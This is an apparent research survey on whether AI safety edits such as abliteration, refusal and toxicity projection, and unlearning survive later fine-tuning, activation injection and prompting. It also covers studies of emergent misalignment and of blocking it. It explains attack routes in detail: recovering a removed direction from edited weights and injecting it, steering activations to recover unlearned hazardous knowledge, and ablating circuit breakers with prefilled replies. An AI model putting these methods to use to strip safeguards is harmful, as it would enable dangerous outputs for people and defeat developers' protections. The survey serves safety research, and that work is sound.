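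*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that, among the many ways of solving a new task, reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tends toward those that change its output probabilities least, whereas supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far from the starting model. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning mostly changes a small part of the weights, spread across all layers. Neither paper studied edited models. If their findings apply to edited models, reinforcement learning would tend to preserve whatever behavior the model starts with, including harmful behavior that someone had already restored.

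### What happened to the edited weights

Glass and colleagues measured how much of the lost writing along d came back with the vector recovery ratio:

ρ = (|d^T W_ft| - |d^T W_edit|) / (|d^T W_orig| - |d^T W_edit|)

The bars denote the length of a row, and the three matrices are the fine-tuned, edited and original versions of W. A ratio of 0 means the matrix writes along d no more strongly than it did just after the edit, and 1 means the original strength has returned. After a full projection, |d^T W_edit| is zero, so ρ is the length of the fine-tuned row divided by the length of the original row. In the two-dimensional example, ρ = 0.03 / 1 = 0.03.

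The ratio was below 0.02 in all 20 runs. For refusal under supervised fine-tuning, where 69% of the behavioral effect disappeared, it averaged 0.010.

Because ρ compares only lengths, it can rise even if the new row is unrelated to the old one. The researchers therefore also calculated a reversal fraction, which counts only the part of the weight change that points back toward the original matrix. In the two-dimensional example this fraction is zero, although ρ is 0.03. Across the 20 runs it averaged 0.09%, with a maximum of 0.79%. The run with the maximum, supervised fine-tuning of SOLAR after its refusal edit, also had the greatest behavioral recovery.

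Across all 20 runs, the correlation between ρ and behavioral recovery was 0.23, which was not statistically significant. With this few runs, a moderate correlation could easily go undetected, so the tiny size of the reversal is much better evidence than the correlation.

Fine-tuning updates were on average 2.9 times larger along the edited direction, d, than along random directions, relative to what the original weights wrote along each direction. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports a similar ratio, 2.1 to 2.5, for the refusal direction in a study where small fine-tuning attacks weakened the refusals of safety-trained models. Large updates along d therefore don't indicate which way the behavior is moving. In Glass and colleagues' data, the ratio was highest, at 4.1, when they applied reinforcement learning to models without refusal, and hardly any refusal returned in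 those runs.

For the six runs that began with a full projection (three Llama models under two training methods), the researchers also measured the angle between the new row and the old one. The mean cosine was 0.071, so the two rows were close to perpendicular. They conclude that about 93% of the update along d points away from the line that would reverse the edit. That figure is too low, because the squared lengths of perpendicular parts add up to the squared length of the whole. At a cosine of 0.071, the part along the old row accounts for 0.071^2, or about 0.5%, of the squared length, which leaves about 99.5% perpendicular to it.

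### How refusal could return around the edit

The near-right angle rules out the explanation that gradient descent rebuilt the old rows in the matrices measured, but the refusal direction may still matter. A row at right angles to r can still write along d, as (0.024, -0.018) does for the input (4, -3). A new row is formed from the inputs seen in training, so it may respond strongly to similar inputs later. If some of those inputs accompany harmful requests, the model could produce its old refusal signal in response to new cues. The new rows are only about 1% as long as the old ones, so this probably doesn't account for all of the recovery, although the signal could add up over many layers.

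Glass and colleagues measured only the attention output matrices and the last matrices of the MLPs. They left out the token embedding and the attention query, key and value matrices, where training could have changed what the model attends to. In Qwen and SOLAR, the partial edit left some of the old row in place, so stronger inputs to the edited matrices would increase the old signal along d even if the edited weights did not change.

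Refusal could also move to a different direction. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, found that the refusal direction tends to drift during ordinary instruction fine-tuning. If the new direction has a cosine of 0.9 with d, its component orthogonal to d has length sqrt(1 - 0.9^2) = 0.44, which the projection did not remove. Training could strengthen that component without writing along d, and measurements along d would not detect the change. Training can teach a behavior without writing along the directions associated with it. When Nadaf blocked weight updates along a persona subspace, fine-tuning still produced misaligned answers at a rate of 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the block.

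Older work on small models suggests that a network will reuse related parts where possible during retraining. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) pruned neurons associated with a concept, such as place names, from DistilBERT and DistilGPT2 and then retrained the models. The concept tended to reappear in neurons that had already represented something similar.

Research on knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights to replace individual facts, offers the most direct evidence that fine-tuning can weaken an edit's effect without changing the edited weights. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) made 100 such edits to Llama2 and then fine-tuned only the layers they had not edited. The success rate of the edits fell from 96% to 72%. With 1,000 edits, it fell from 100% to 60%. Fine-tuning every layer did less harm, leaving the success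 rate at 98% with 100 edits and 91% with 1,000. Cheng and colleagues suggest that training fewer layers forces larger changes in each one.

They also found that a model which loses an edited fact doesn't necessarily return to its original answer. In one case, the edit had changed an answer from "Paris" to "Philadelphia", and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". So the loss of an edit's effect doesn't prove that the original mechanism has returned. In similar experiments on GPT-2 XL, *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that edited facts were generally more fragile than knowledge from the model's original training. Replacing a fact differs from projecting out a direction, but both are small, late changes that have to persist despite everything the model learned earlier.

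Deliberate retraining can make an abliterated model safer while restoring few explicit refusals. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) started from an abliterated Llama 3 8B and used probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect harmful answers. It trained the model to produce activations that the probes classed as harmless, and kept updating the probes as the model changed. With the best set of probes, the model's harmfulness score fell from 0.76 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of its replies. The model instead reinterpreted requests, for example by answering a question about bombs with a harmless recipe, or produced broken text.

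The researchers then abliterated the retrained models again. Their harmfulness scores changed by between -0.03 and +0.07, whereas abliteration raised the ordinary Llama 3 8B's score from 0.09 to 0.76. The safety gained from retraining evidently didn't depend on the kind of refusal direction that abliteration removes.

Glass and colleagues similarly predict that removing the same direction from their own models a second time would not remove the refusals that had come back, but they didn't test this. Projecting d out again, or measuring how strongly the fine-tuned models write along d on harmful requests, would help show whether the refusals came back through a revived signal along d or through a new route.

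### How far the result carries

Glass and colleagues measured accidental recovery of refusal, so their result is not an upper limit on what a deliberate attack could achieve. An attacker could train only on examples of the removed behavior, or write the old direction directly back into the weights. It is also hard to predict how much refusal would return with more or fewer refusals in the training data, since they used one dataset per training method and never varied their share.

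The results cover full fine-tuning of models with up to 14 billion parameters. Glass and colleagues expect edits to persist in the weights at least as well under LoRA as under full fine-tuning, because LoRA has less freedom to change the weights. This is plausible for ordinary training, but a rank-one addition is enough to reverse an edit deliberately. Even if LoRA left the edit intact, the behavior could still return through other changes to the model.

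The 69% loss partly repaired a safeguard, because the behavior that returned was refusal. It doesn't show how much toxicity ordinary fine-tuning would restore to a detoxified model. But the gradient argument applies regardless of what d represents, so such a model could become toxic again while its edit stayed almost intact.

### Checking an edited model

A developer could check whether an edit survived fine-tuning by measuring how strongly the edited matrices write along d. In Glass and colleagues' three Llama models, the developer would have found the projection more than 98% intact after supervised fine-tuning, yet the models refused between 45% and 63% of harmful requests, up from 8% or less. An intact edit is therefore not evidence that the behavior is still absent.

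Glass and colleagues recommend testing the behavior itself again after every round of fine-tuning, separately for each model, because the five models differed so much. They prefer steering activations at run time when the provider controls how the model runs, because the provider can estimate a new direction after training.

The amount of safety that appears to return also depends on the test. Counting refusals would have missed nearly all of the safety that the probe-trained Llama regained, because the model rarely refused but had mostly stopped giving harmful answers.

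## Training with a direction blocked

In the experiments by Glass and colleagues, refusal partly returned after training, although their edits stayed almost intact. The training did not block the old direction, so the model could have learned to write along it again. In a harder test, researchers train a model on data that rewards harmful behavior and block the harmful direction at every step. If the behavior still appears, the model must have another way to produce it.

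### Emergent misalignment

Most of these tests use emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the answers never mentioned. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions unrelated to code, and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48 questions. The broad misbehavior largely disappeared when the team presented the same code as material for a security course. Training on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports can have the same effect.

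In these tests, researchers block broad misalignment rather than toxicity or refusal. As with toxicity, it is a safety failure if the misalignment returns.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found the effect consistently across repeated runs in only 2 of 12 open models, and it appeared late in training, when the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that both the misalignment and its reversal by further training were highly sensitive to surface features of the data, such as answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate for the same outputs changes substantially with the judge model or scoring threshold. Rates from different studies are therefore not comparable.

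### BLOCK-EM

In February 2026, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried to prevent emergent misalignment by penalizing the internal features that cause it. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, each with its own direction. From the features at layer 20, they chose 20 in three steps:

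1. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on incorrect financial advice until it was broadly misaligned, then listed the features whose average activation had changed most.
2. They kept features that worked in both directions. Pushing the original model along such a feature caused misalignment, and pushing the misaligned copy the other way reduced it.
3. They ranked these features by how large an effect each could have before the answers became incoherent.

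They then fine-tuned the original model again, with a frozen copy as a reference. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty at each token is

penalty = max(0, z_new - z_original)^2

where z is the feature's activation in each model. For a feature that falls with misalignment, the two terms swap places. If the original activation is 2.0, a rise to 2.5 costs 0.25 and a fall to 1.5 costs nothing. A number λ sets how much weight the penalty has relative to the ordinary training loss. The features can stay at their original level, whereas a projection would remove them entirely.

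After one pass through 5,900 training examples without the penalty, 40% of the model's answers to general test prompts were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model. With a penalty weight of λ = 1,000, the rate was 21%. With λ = 100,000 it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were incoherent. Averaged over six training domains, an intermediate setting reduced misalignment by 93% and added 2.7 percentage points of incoherent answers. Penalizing the features found with financial advice also reduced misalignment in the other domains. Penalizing random features reduced it only partly at best.

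The block barely affected the models' tendency to give the bad advice they had been trained to give. At the intermediate setting, that tendency fell by about 4% in relative terms.

### How misalignment came back

Misalignment gradually returned with longer training, even under strong penalties. In the run that Ustaomeroglu and Qu examined most closely (λ = 3,000), misalignment reached about 32% after two epochs. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the model had not strengthened the 20 blocked features.

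The researchers considered three explanations for why the misalignment returned. The features might have changed their meaning during training, so that the penalty no longer targeted what it was meant to. The autoencoder still reconstructed layer 20's activations well, which makes this less likely but doesn't exclude it. Layers 21 to 32, which the penalty can't influence, might have learned to produce the misalignment, but it also returned when the researchers froze those layers. The third possibility was that other directions at layer 20 now carried the misalignment.

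To find where the misalignment arose, the researchers used activation patching, which replaces chosen activations in one model with those another model computes for the same text. They replaced the misaligned model's layer-20 vector for each generated token with the original model's. Misaligned answers fell to 0%, none of the answers were incoherent, and 2% were refusals. The signal was already present at layer 20, since the later layers kept the misaligned model's weights and could not have been producing the misalignment by themselves.

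That patch replaces the entire vector, so it identifies a layer but not the directions within it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu therefore repeated their feature search on the misaligned model and found other layer-20 features that could control the behavior. They scored each feature by adding the misalignment it could cause in the original model to the amount it could remove from a misaligned one. The new features averaged 14%, compared with 24% for the original 20, but there were evidently enough of them to sustain misalignment. When a larger set of 100 features that included new ones was blocked, misalignment stayed lower throughout longer training.

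Chen, Arditi and colleagues had encountered a similar problem in *Persona Vectors* (2025), where they penalized movement along the direction for a character trait during fine-tuning. According to Nadaf's summary, the penalty failed because the model learned to represent the trait along other directions.

A concept can also survive in a form that no single direction captures. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that projecting a concept out of an image model can leave information about it in the covariance of the activations, meaning how they vary together. Suppose one coordinate is always 0 for harmless requests, and is +1 or -1 equally often for harmful ones. The difference of means is 0, but the square of the coordinate separates the two groups perfectly. Such cases seem to be the exception, because in most settings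 Fel and colleagues tested, a newly fitted linear probe could still find the concept after training.

*Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* had already shown, in pruning experiments on small models, that concepts can move during retraining. Removing the half of DistilBERT's neurons most associated with place names lowered its F1 score for recognizing names (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) from 0.937 to 0.034. Two epochs of retraining raised the score to 0.915, and the concept shifted toward earlier layers. This is weaker evidence than BLOCK-EM, because the retraining data labeled the names directly. In DistilGPT2, pruning random neurons did more damage than pruning the place-name neurons, and the model recovered from that as well.

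### Projecting the direction out during training

Nadaf used a stricter block, projecting a persona subspace out of the activations throughout fine-tuning. To find the subspace, he had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answers twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected who was supposedly speaking. Projecting out this subspace reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while projecting out a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Misalignment did not return in a second epoch.

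The algebra suggests why a projection can hold where a penalty fails. With one direction d, the later layers receive (I - d d^T)h instead of h, where I is the identity matrix. Moving h along d changes what they receive by

(I - d d^T)d = d - d = 0

so at that point the loss can't depend on the coefficient along d, and training has no reason to build it up. A one-time weight projection doesn't have this property.

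However, Nadaf's projection also eliminated the narrow behavior. The share of answers that followed the harmful training task fell from 0.902 to 0. He couldn't determine whether the projection had removed a structure specific to misalignment or the model's ability to represent a bad character at all.

Timing also mattered. When Nadaf projected the subspace out of the model's activations only after it had become misaligned, just 36% of the misalignment disappeared. His block on weight updates along the subspace had no effect even during training. One likely reason is that a matrix W writes d^T W z along a direction d, and the block holds the row d^T W constant but not the input z. If the row is (0.6, 0.8) and changes in earlier layers move z from (1, 1) to (2, 2), the matrix writes 2.8 along d instead of 1.4. A full weight projection sets the row to zero, so changes in z have no effect along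 d until later training changes the row.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found that the outcome also depends on the training data and the kind of block. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA and ablated a persona direction during training only. The model was misaligned in 2.0% of its coherent prose answers, compared with 5.1% when they ablated a random direction. It still wrote insecure code almost as often as the random-direction control (8.0% compared with 10.4%).

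For bad medical advice, Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned all the weights and subtracted a persona vector during training instead of projecting it out. Misalignment rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32B model and from 24% to 50% in a 7B model. Subtracting random vectors caused no increase. They suggest that training compensates for the subtraction because the direction is part of the solution for learning bad medical advice, whereas it is a convenient shortcut for learning insecure code.

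Suppose the data reward a coefficient of 2 along d, and every forward pass subtracts 4. The model has to learn to write 6. When the subtraction stops, the coefficient is 6, more than training without any block would have produced. A projection sets the coefficient to zero whatever the model writes, so it doesn't create this incentive. The backfire is therefore consistent with Nadaf's result, but it shows that "blocking a direction" covers operations with opposite effects.

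### Whether misalignment has one shared direction

A defender has to choose what to block before knowing what data someone will train on. The choice is much easier if every kind of harmful training uses the same direction.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that models trained on different harmful datasets learn largely the same direction for misalignment. The directions they extracted from these models mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8, and a direction from one model could suppress misalignment in another. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also found a strong similarity between one of the main directions for insecure code and one for toxic text.

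There is also evidence that models misaligned by different training data rely on some of the same attention heads. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one each on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. In each copy they identified the five attention heads that contributed most to its misalignment direction, and three of these heads were the same in every copy. In a test with only nine prompts, replacing the five heads' outputs with those of the original model lowered misalignment from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical copy, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial copy and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports copy.

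In August 2026, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, challenged the idea of a general direction. They found high similarity between datasets in a similar format, but much less between advice and code:

| Model | Training data compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
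| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | -0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |

Another experiment tested whether a misalignment direction found in one model also works in another. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. Ablating the code direction may have removed something that suppressed misalignment in the medical model. No random direction was ablated for comparison, so the increase might also come from disturbing the model in general.

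Drake and Eberstadt's results support the narrower claim that directions don't always transfer. Ablating a medical-advice model's own direction cut its misalignment from about 21% to 10%, while ablating a direction from insecure-code training did not reduce it. Drake and Eberstadt also question how much a high cosine similarity means, because activations vary far more along some directions than others, which can make unrelated directions look similar. After they corrected for this, the similarity between the financial and sports directions fell from 0.57 to 0.04. The highest corrected similarity was 0.27, between the insecure-code and medical-advice directions.

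The evidence fits a partly shared subspace better than one universal direction. Haseeb and Tahir used only advice datasets, where similarity is highest, so their result doesn't conflict with Li and colleagues'. Nadaf found that code shared most of the persona subspace, but he extracted that subspace by changing the system prompt of an unmodified model, which may not match what fine-tuning on code changes. A defender who blocks a direction estimated from bad advice therefore can't assume that it also covers training on harmful code.

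### An attacker who trains on harmful data

Weight projection hinders harmful fine-tuning less than any of these blocks, because it is applied once and doesn't constrain later training. BLOCK-EM kept its penalty active at every step, and misalignment still returned during the second pass through 5,900 examples. A projection alone is therefore unlikely to stop someone who keeps training the model.

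Someone who wanted to make a detoxified model abusive again may not need to train for long, because they could train it directly on abuse. Broad misalignment was a side effect in these experiments, so the closer comparison is the bad advice that BLOCK-EM's models were trained to give. They learned to give it almost as well as they would have without the block. Nadaf's projection did stop the directly rewarded behavior, but it had to stay active during training, and anyone who downloads a model can leave it out. The provider of a fine-tuning service could enforce the projection if it knew which subspace to remove and could accept losing some legitimate abilities, such as writing a convincing villain.

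The comparison with projection has several weak points. BLOCK-EM limits 20 features at one layer, while GLOSS removes its toxic subspace from the MLPs of many layers, which might leave fewer substitutes for what was removed. But a detoxified model probably retains much of what it needs to produce toxic language, so restoring toxicity could take less training than creating a new misaligned persona. None of these experiments projected a direction out of the weights once and then trained the model on the removed behavior, so we can't infer from them how many harmful examples an attacker would need.

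These studies are even less informative about abliteration. Someone repairing an abliterated model would train it to refuse, and none of the studies blocked a refusal direction during that kind of training.

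## Adding activations back at run time

Someone who controls how a model runs can try to restore a removed behavior without training by adding a vector to the residual stream during the forward pass. Weight projection does not stop this activation injection.

### Why the edit does not block an injected vector

Weight projection guarantees only that the edited matrix's output has no component along d. An injected vector bypasses that matrix and enters the residual stream after the matrix's output has been added, so the next layer receives the sum of the stream and the vector.

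In the two-dimensional example, the edited matrix turns the input (1, 1) into (0.16, -0.12). Adding 1.4d gives

(0.16, -0.12) + 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.16 + 0.84, -0.12 + 1.12) = (1, 1)

which is exactly what the original matrix wrote.

Later layers respond because the edit left the reading matrices alone. If R is a reading matrix and c is the strength of the injection, then, leaving out layer normalization,

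R(h + c d) = R h + c R d

The term R d is the same in the edited and original models, so the attention heads and MLPs still receive the same signal from d.

Projecting d out of every writing matrix makes the injection more stable, because later layers can no longer write along d and cancel part of the added activation. The coefficient along d therefore stays at c up to the final layer.

The attacker needs to know d. Taking a difference of means on the fully edited model won't work, because every activation there has a coefficient of zero along d. The attacker could instead get d from the original model or from the edited weights. Each edited matrix W' satisfies d^T W' = 0, so it can't write along d. Large weight matrices rarely have such a direction by chance, so d is easy to find.

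### What a fixed vector cannot restore

The match in the example is exact only because the edit had removed a coefficient of 1.4 for that particular input. In general the edit removes d^T W z, which changes with z, so

W'z + c d = Wz + (c - d^T W z) d

The term in brackets is the error. With c = 1.4, the input (2, 2) gets back a coefficient of 1.4 along d, only half of its original 2.8. The input (4, -3) also gets 1.4, although its original coefficient was 0. Removing the error for every input would require the old row d^T W, and anyone who has that row can undo the edit.

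This limit matters little to an attacker who wants abusive replies to every prompt. It matters more for refusal, which is useful only if the model refuses some requests and answers others. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal vector to an unedited Gemma 7B, the model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Because the coefficient starts at zero in a fully projected model, adding c d sets it to c for every prompt. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* tested an operation with the same result at a single layer, on ten models with unedited weights. With the coefficient at its typical harmful level, Llama 3 8B refused to give career advice. At the typical harmless level, it began to answer a request to build a botnet. The same paper reports that Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction, added the difference-of-means vector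 back, and found that refusal returned. This is close to a direct test of injection into a projected model, and it suggests that injection can make an abliterated model refuse again, but not that the model would refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones.

A fixed vector is even more limited if the edit removed several directions, as GLOSS does, because the original matrices added a different mixture of them for each input. The vector restores only one mixture, so it might bring back some kinds of toxic language but not others.

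Refusal can also involve several directions. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, 2026) used weight projection to remove backdoors, hidden behaviors set off by a trigger phrase. Projecting out the backdoor direction alone also made the models less safe, because it overlapped with refusal directions. Most of the overlap lay outside the main refusal direction, so their method protects four refusal directions instead of one. Adding back the main direction would not repair damage to the others.

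### Projecting the reading matrices as well

A defender could also remove d from what each reading matrix takes in, by replacing R with

R' = R - R d d^T

The projection is on the right here because it acts on the matrix's input. Since R'd = R d - R d = 0,

R'(h + c d) = R'h

and an injection along d no longer reaches the matrix's output directly, however strong it is.

In a fully projected model, this second edit would not change ordinary behavior, because the stream has no component along d. In a model edited with ProFS or GLOSS, the embeddings and attention heads still write along the toxic directions, and the reading matrices would stop responding to that content. This might lower toxicity further, but it could also make the model worse at understanding abusive text in a prompt.

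Three routes would stay open:

- **Layer normalization:** it rescales the whole stream, so a long injected vector shrinks everything else. In the example, the injection raises the length from 0.2 to 1.41, and the rest of the stream reaches the next layer at about one-seventh of its former strength. This could disrupt the model, though disruption is not the same as restoring the removed behavior.
- **Other directions:** the edit blocks only d, so an injection along a related direction still gets through in part.
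- **Other places:** an attacker who knows the original R can add c R d to the output of R', inside the layer, and reproduce the old response exactly.

Editing the reading matrices therefore makes injection harder, but it can't protect a model from someone who can change any of its activations.

### Bringing back unlearned knowledge

Most of the measured results come from unlearned models rather than projected ones, and what came back was knowledge, not toxicity or refusal.

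Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering*, computed their vector from the question alone. They replaced the names in a question about Harry Potter to make anonymous versions of it, then subtracted the average activation for those versions from the activation for the original. The resulting vector represents the subject but not the answer. They added it while the model produced the first token of its reply.

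Their main target was a version of Llama-2 Chat that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They sampled 2,000 answers to each of 62 questions and scored how well word frequencies distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The original model scored 0.98, the unlearned model 0.75, and the unlearned model with injection 0.92, so injection recovered about 74% of the drop caused by unlearning.

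The attack failed on narrower facts. On TOFU, a set of facts about invented authors, it reduced the frequency of correct answers or left it unchanged for almost all of the 40 questions. In GPT-2 XL, where the team had replaced individual facts, injection weakened the false answer without restoring the true one. The team suggests that the vector can reactivate many internal links for a broad subject but few for a single fact. But the tests also used different models and unlearning methods, so the breadth of the subject may not be the reason.

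### Unlearning and injection across languages

Later work shows that injection can recover narrow facts too. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B the facts, then trained the models to say they didn't know the answers to questions on 1% of the authors covered in TOFU. A separate language model judged whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer.

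Unlearning in one language often left the facts accessible in another. This table shows Qwen's score on the forgotten authors in the language in which it had learned about them, and the change in points after unlearning in each language:

| Learned and tested in | Score before | Unlearned in English | In Chinese | In German | In Russian | In Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | -90 | -7 | -17 | -13 | -16 |
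| Chinese | 82 | 0 | -77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | -41 | -3 | -86 | -10 | -8 |
| Russian | 95 | -10 | -6 | -11 | -90 | -3 |
| Turkish | 99 | -55 | -17 | -29 | -16 | -95 |

Unlearning transferred best between languages that share a script or a family. Unlearning in English affected German and Turkish more than unlearning in those languages affected English. Facts learned in Chinese survived unlearning in every other language. A developer who unlearns and tests in only one language could therefore badly overestimate how much the model has forgotten.

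Unlearning in one language carried over to another even when the model answered poorly in the first. The model that had learned the facts in Turkish scored only 11 when asked in English, yet unlearning in English cut its Turkish score by 55 points. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to a representation that the model uses for all five languages. Unlearning left activations in the early and middle layers largely unchanged and mainly altered the later layers, which turn that representation into words.

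To reverse the unlearning, the researchers trained another copy of the model to forget different authors. They averaged the difference between this copy's activations and those of the model before unlearning, using only English questions about those authors. Subtracting this vector from the activations of the original unlearned model recovered about 50% of the forgotten knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. The English vector also worked in the other four languages. In Qwen, a vector from Chinese questions recovered from 38% in Russian to 68% in English, while random vectors recovered much less.

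A single vector computed without the forgotten facts could not have contained the answers to questions about them, so the answers must still have been in the weights. The result also weakens the explanation based on breadth, because the recovered facts were the same kind of narrow facts that Seyitoğlu and colleagues had failed to recover. Their vector pointed toward the subject of the question, whereas Xiang and colleagues reversed the shift that unlearning had caused.

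The recovery figures are upper limits, since the team tuned the strength and location of the injection on the test questions. The method also requires the model from before unlearning, and anyone who has that model can get the answers from it directly. The results are better evidence about what remains in the weights than about what an attacker with only the unlearned model could recover.

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues retested the 2024 attack in *The Geometry of Ignorance* (November 2026). They applied five unlearning methods to three models and three broad subjects: Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare. Only gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the correct answers less likely, consistently kept the attack near chance on all three models.

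Gradient ascent may not have erased the knowledge, though. In Llama-3-8B, it eliminated all measured overlap with the correct answers but barely changed how consistently the model's activations represented the subject. When Xiang and colleagues tested gradient ascent on Gemma, their vector had recovery scores of 42% to 81%, depending on the language. Evidently, one vector can fail on an unlearned model where another works, so a single failed injection is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

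### Removing what unlearning added

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, recovered hazardous knowledge by removing components from the stream instead of adding a vector. They subtracted a model's original weights from its unlearned weights and applied SVD to the difference to find the main directions in which unlearning had changed each matrix's output. While the model ran, they ablated any of these directions along which the activations looked abnormal compared with those on ordinary text.

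The test used a version of Zephyr 7B trained with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's activations on hazardous subjects. A stricter setting flagged 0.94% of ordinary conversations as abnormal, and a looser one flagged 8.54%.

| Zephyr 7B | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% |
| After unlearning | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% |
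| With ablation, stricter setting | 39.7% | 31.4% | 56.5% |
| With ablation, looser setting | 56.2% | 34.3% | 57.0% |

Zhong and Raghunathan describe the best result as recovering 76.92% of the original performance in biology and 38.61% in cybersecurity. These are shares of the accuracy that unlearning had removed. For biology,

(56.2 - 31.2) / (63.7 - 31.2) = 25.0 / 32.5 = 76.92%

The same attack didn't work well on the Harry Potter model. When the model was asked about the giant spider Aragog, its answer attributed the spider to a story about "Harry Huggins". With ablation, the answer named the Harry Potter series but credited the books to R.L. Stine. The attack by Seyitoğlu and colleagues had worked much better on a model unlearned in the same way, but they scored thousands of sampled answers, which can reveal knowledge that may not appear in a single reply.

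Ablation would fail against a projected model, because projection removes a component instead of adding one. The weight difference is -d d^T W, so SVD would immediately find d, but ablating d would have no effect because the edited matrices already produce no output along it. An attacker would have to add d back as a fixed vector, which can't vary with the input as the removed component did. The high recovery from RMU therefore can't be used to predict how much toxicity or refusal would return after adding d back.

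### Bringing back willingness

WMDP doesn't measure willingness. The recovered Zephyr answered more multiple-choice questions correctly, but that doesn't show whether it would comply with a dangerous request.

Zhong and Raghunathan separately tested whether ablation could restore a model's willingness to comply with harmful requests when the model had never lost the underlying knowledge. They used a Llama 3 8B model trained with circuit breakers, a defense that disrupts a model's activations when it starts to produce harmful content. They combined ablation with a prefilled opening, which makes the reply begin as if the model had already agreed, and the attack succeeded on HarmBench at a rate of 82.08%. Prefilling alone had a success rate of 0%, so the attack needed the ablation.

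Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, wanted to find a direction for an "evil" persona in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Computing a difference of means requires examples of the behavior, and the model refused to write any. The researchers therefore estimated the direction from a publicly available fine-tuned version with weaker safeguards and injected it into the unmodified model.

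The persona score peaked at 61.6 on a scale from 0 to 100, with a spread of ±44.4. With a spread that wide, most replies must have scored near one end of the scale or the other, so the injection worked strongly on some prompts and hardly at all on others. Where it failed, refusals reappeared in the model's chain of thought. The reasoning included statements that it was heading toward harmful content and then returned to the safety policy, even though the researchers injected the vector at every step. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI's training, which trains the model to refer to safety policies as it reasons.

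This experiment tested whether injection can overcome safety training, since nothing had been projected out of gpt-oss-20b. The result suggests that hiding or deleting a direction in one model offers little protection if a closely related model still has it. The size of the effect is less certain because the researchers didn't compare the vector with random ones and used gpt-oss-20b itself to score the replies. The test questions also included everyday dilemmas, such as what to do with a neighbor's lost wallet, so a high score reflects malicious intent rather than dangerous knowledge.

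## New prompts against edited models

A new prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it can restore a behavior only by using computations the edit left intact or by supplying what the edit removed.

### What a prompt can reach

If the direction d was fully projected out of every matrix and bias that writes to the residual stream, no prompt can make the model write along d. A behavior that returns under a new prompt must therefore use other directions.

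If an edit removes only part of a direction, a prompt can still make the edited matrix write along it. In the two-dimensional example, subtracting half of the component left a coefficient of 0.7 for the input (1, 1). The input (2, 2) gives 1.4, the original matrix's coefficient for (1, 1). Layer normalization limits how far a prompt can scale an input, but a prompt may still produce inputs that get a stronger response from the remaining half. ProFS and GLOSS leave the embeddings and attention heads unedited, so these can also add toxic content to the residual stream.

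A prompt can restore much of a behavior even after the direction for that behavior has been fully projected out of a model's weights. After Arditi and colleagues projected the refusal direction out of Llama-2 7B, the model's default system prompt restored much of its refusal. The prompt must have worked through a mechanism other than the refusal direction.

Prompt attacks differ in what they add and in what a success implies:

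| Attack | What changes in the prompt | What a success implies |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | The wording, language or format of the request | The ability survived, and the edit depended on surface features |
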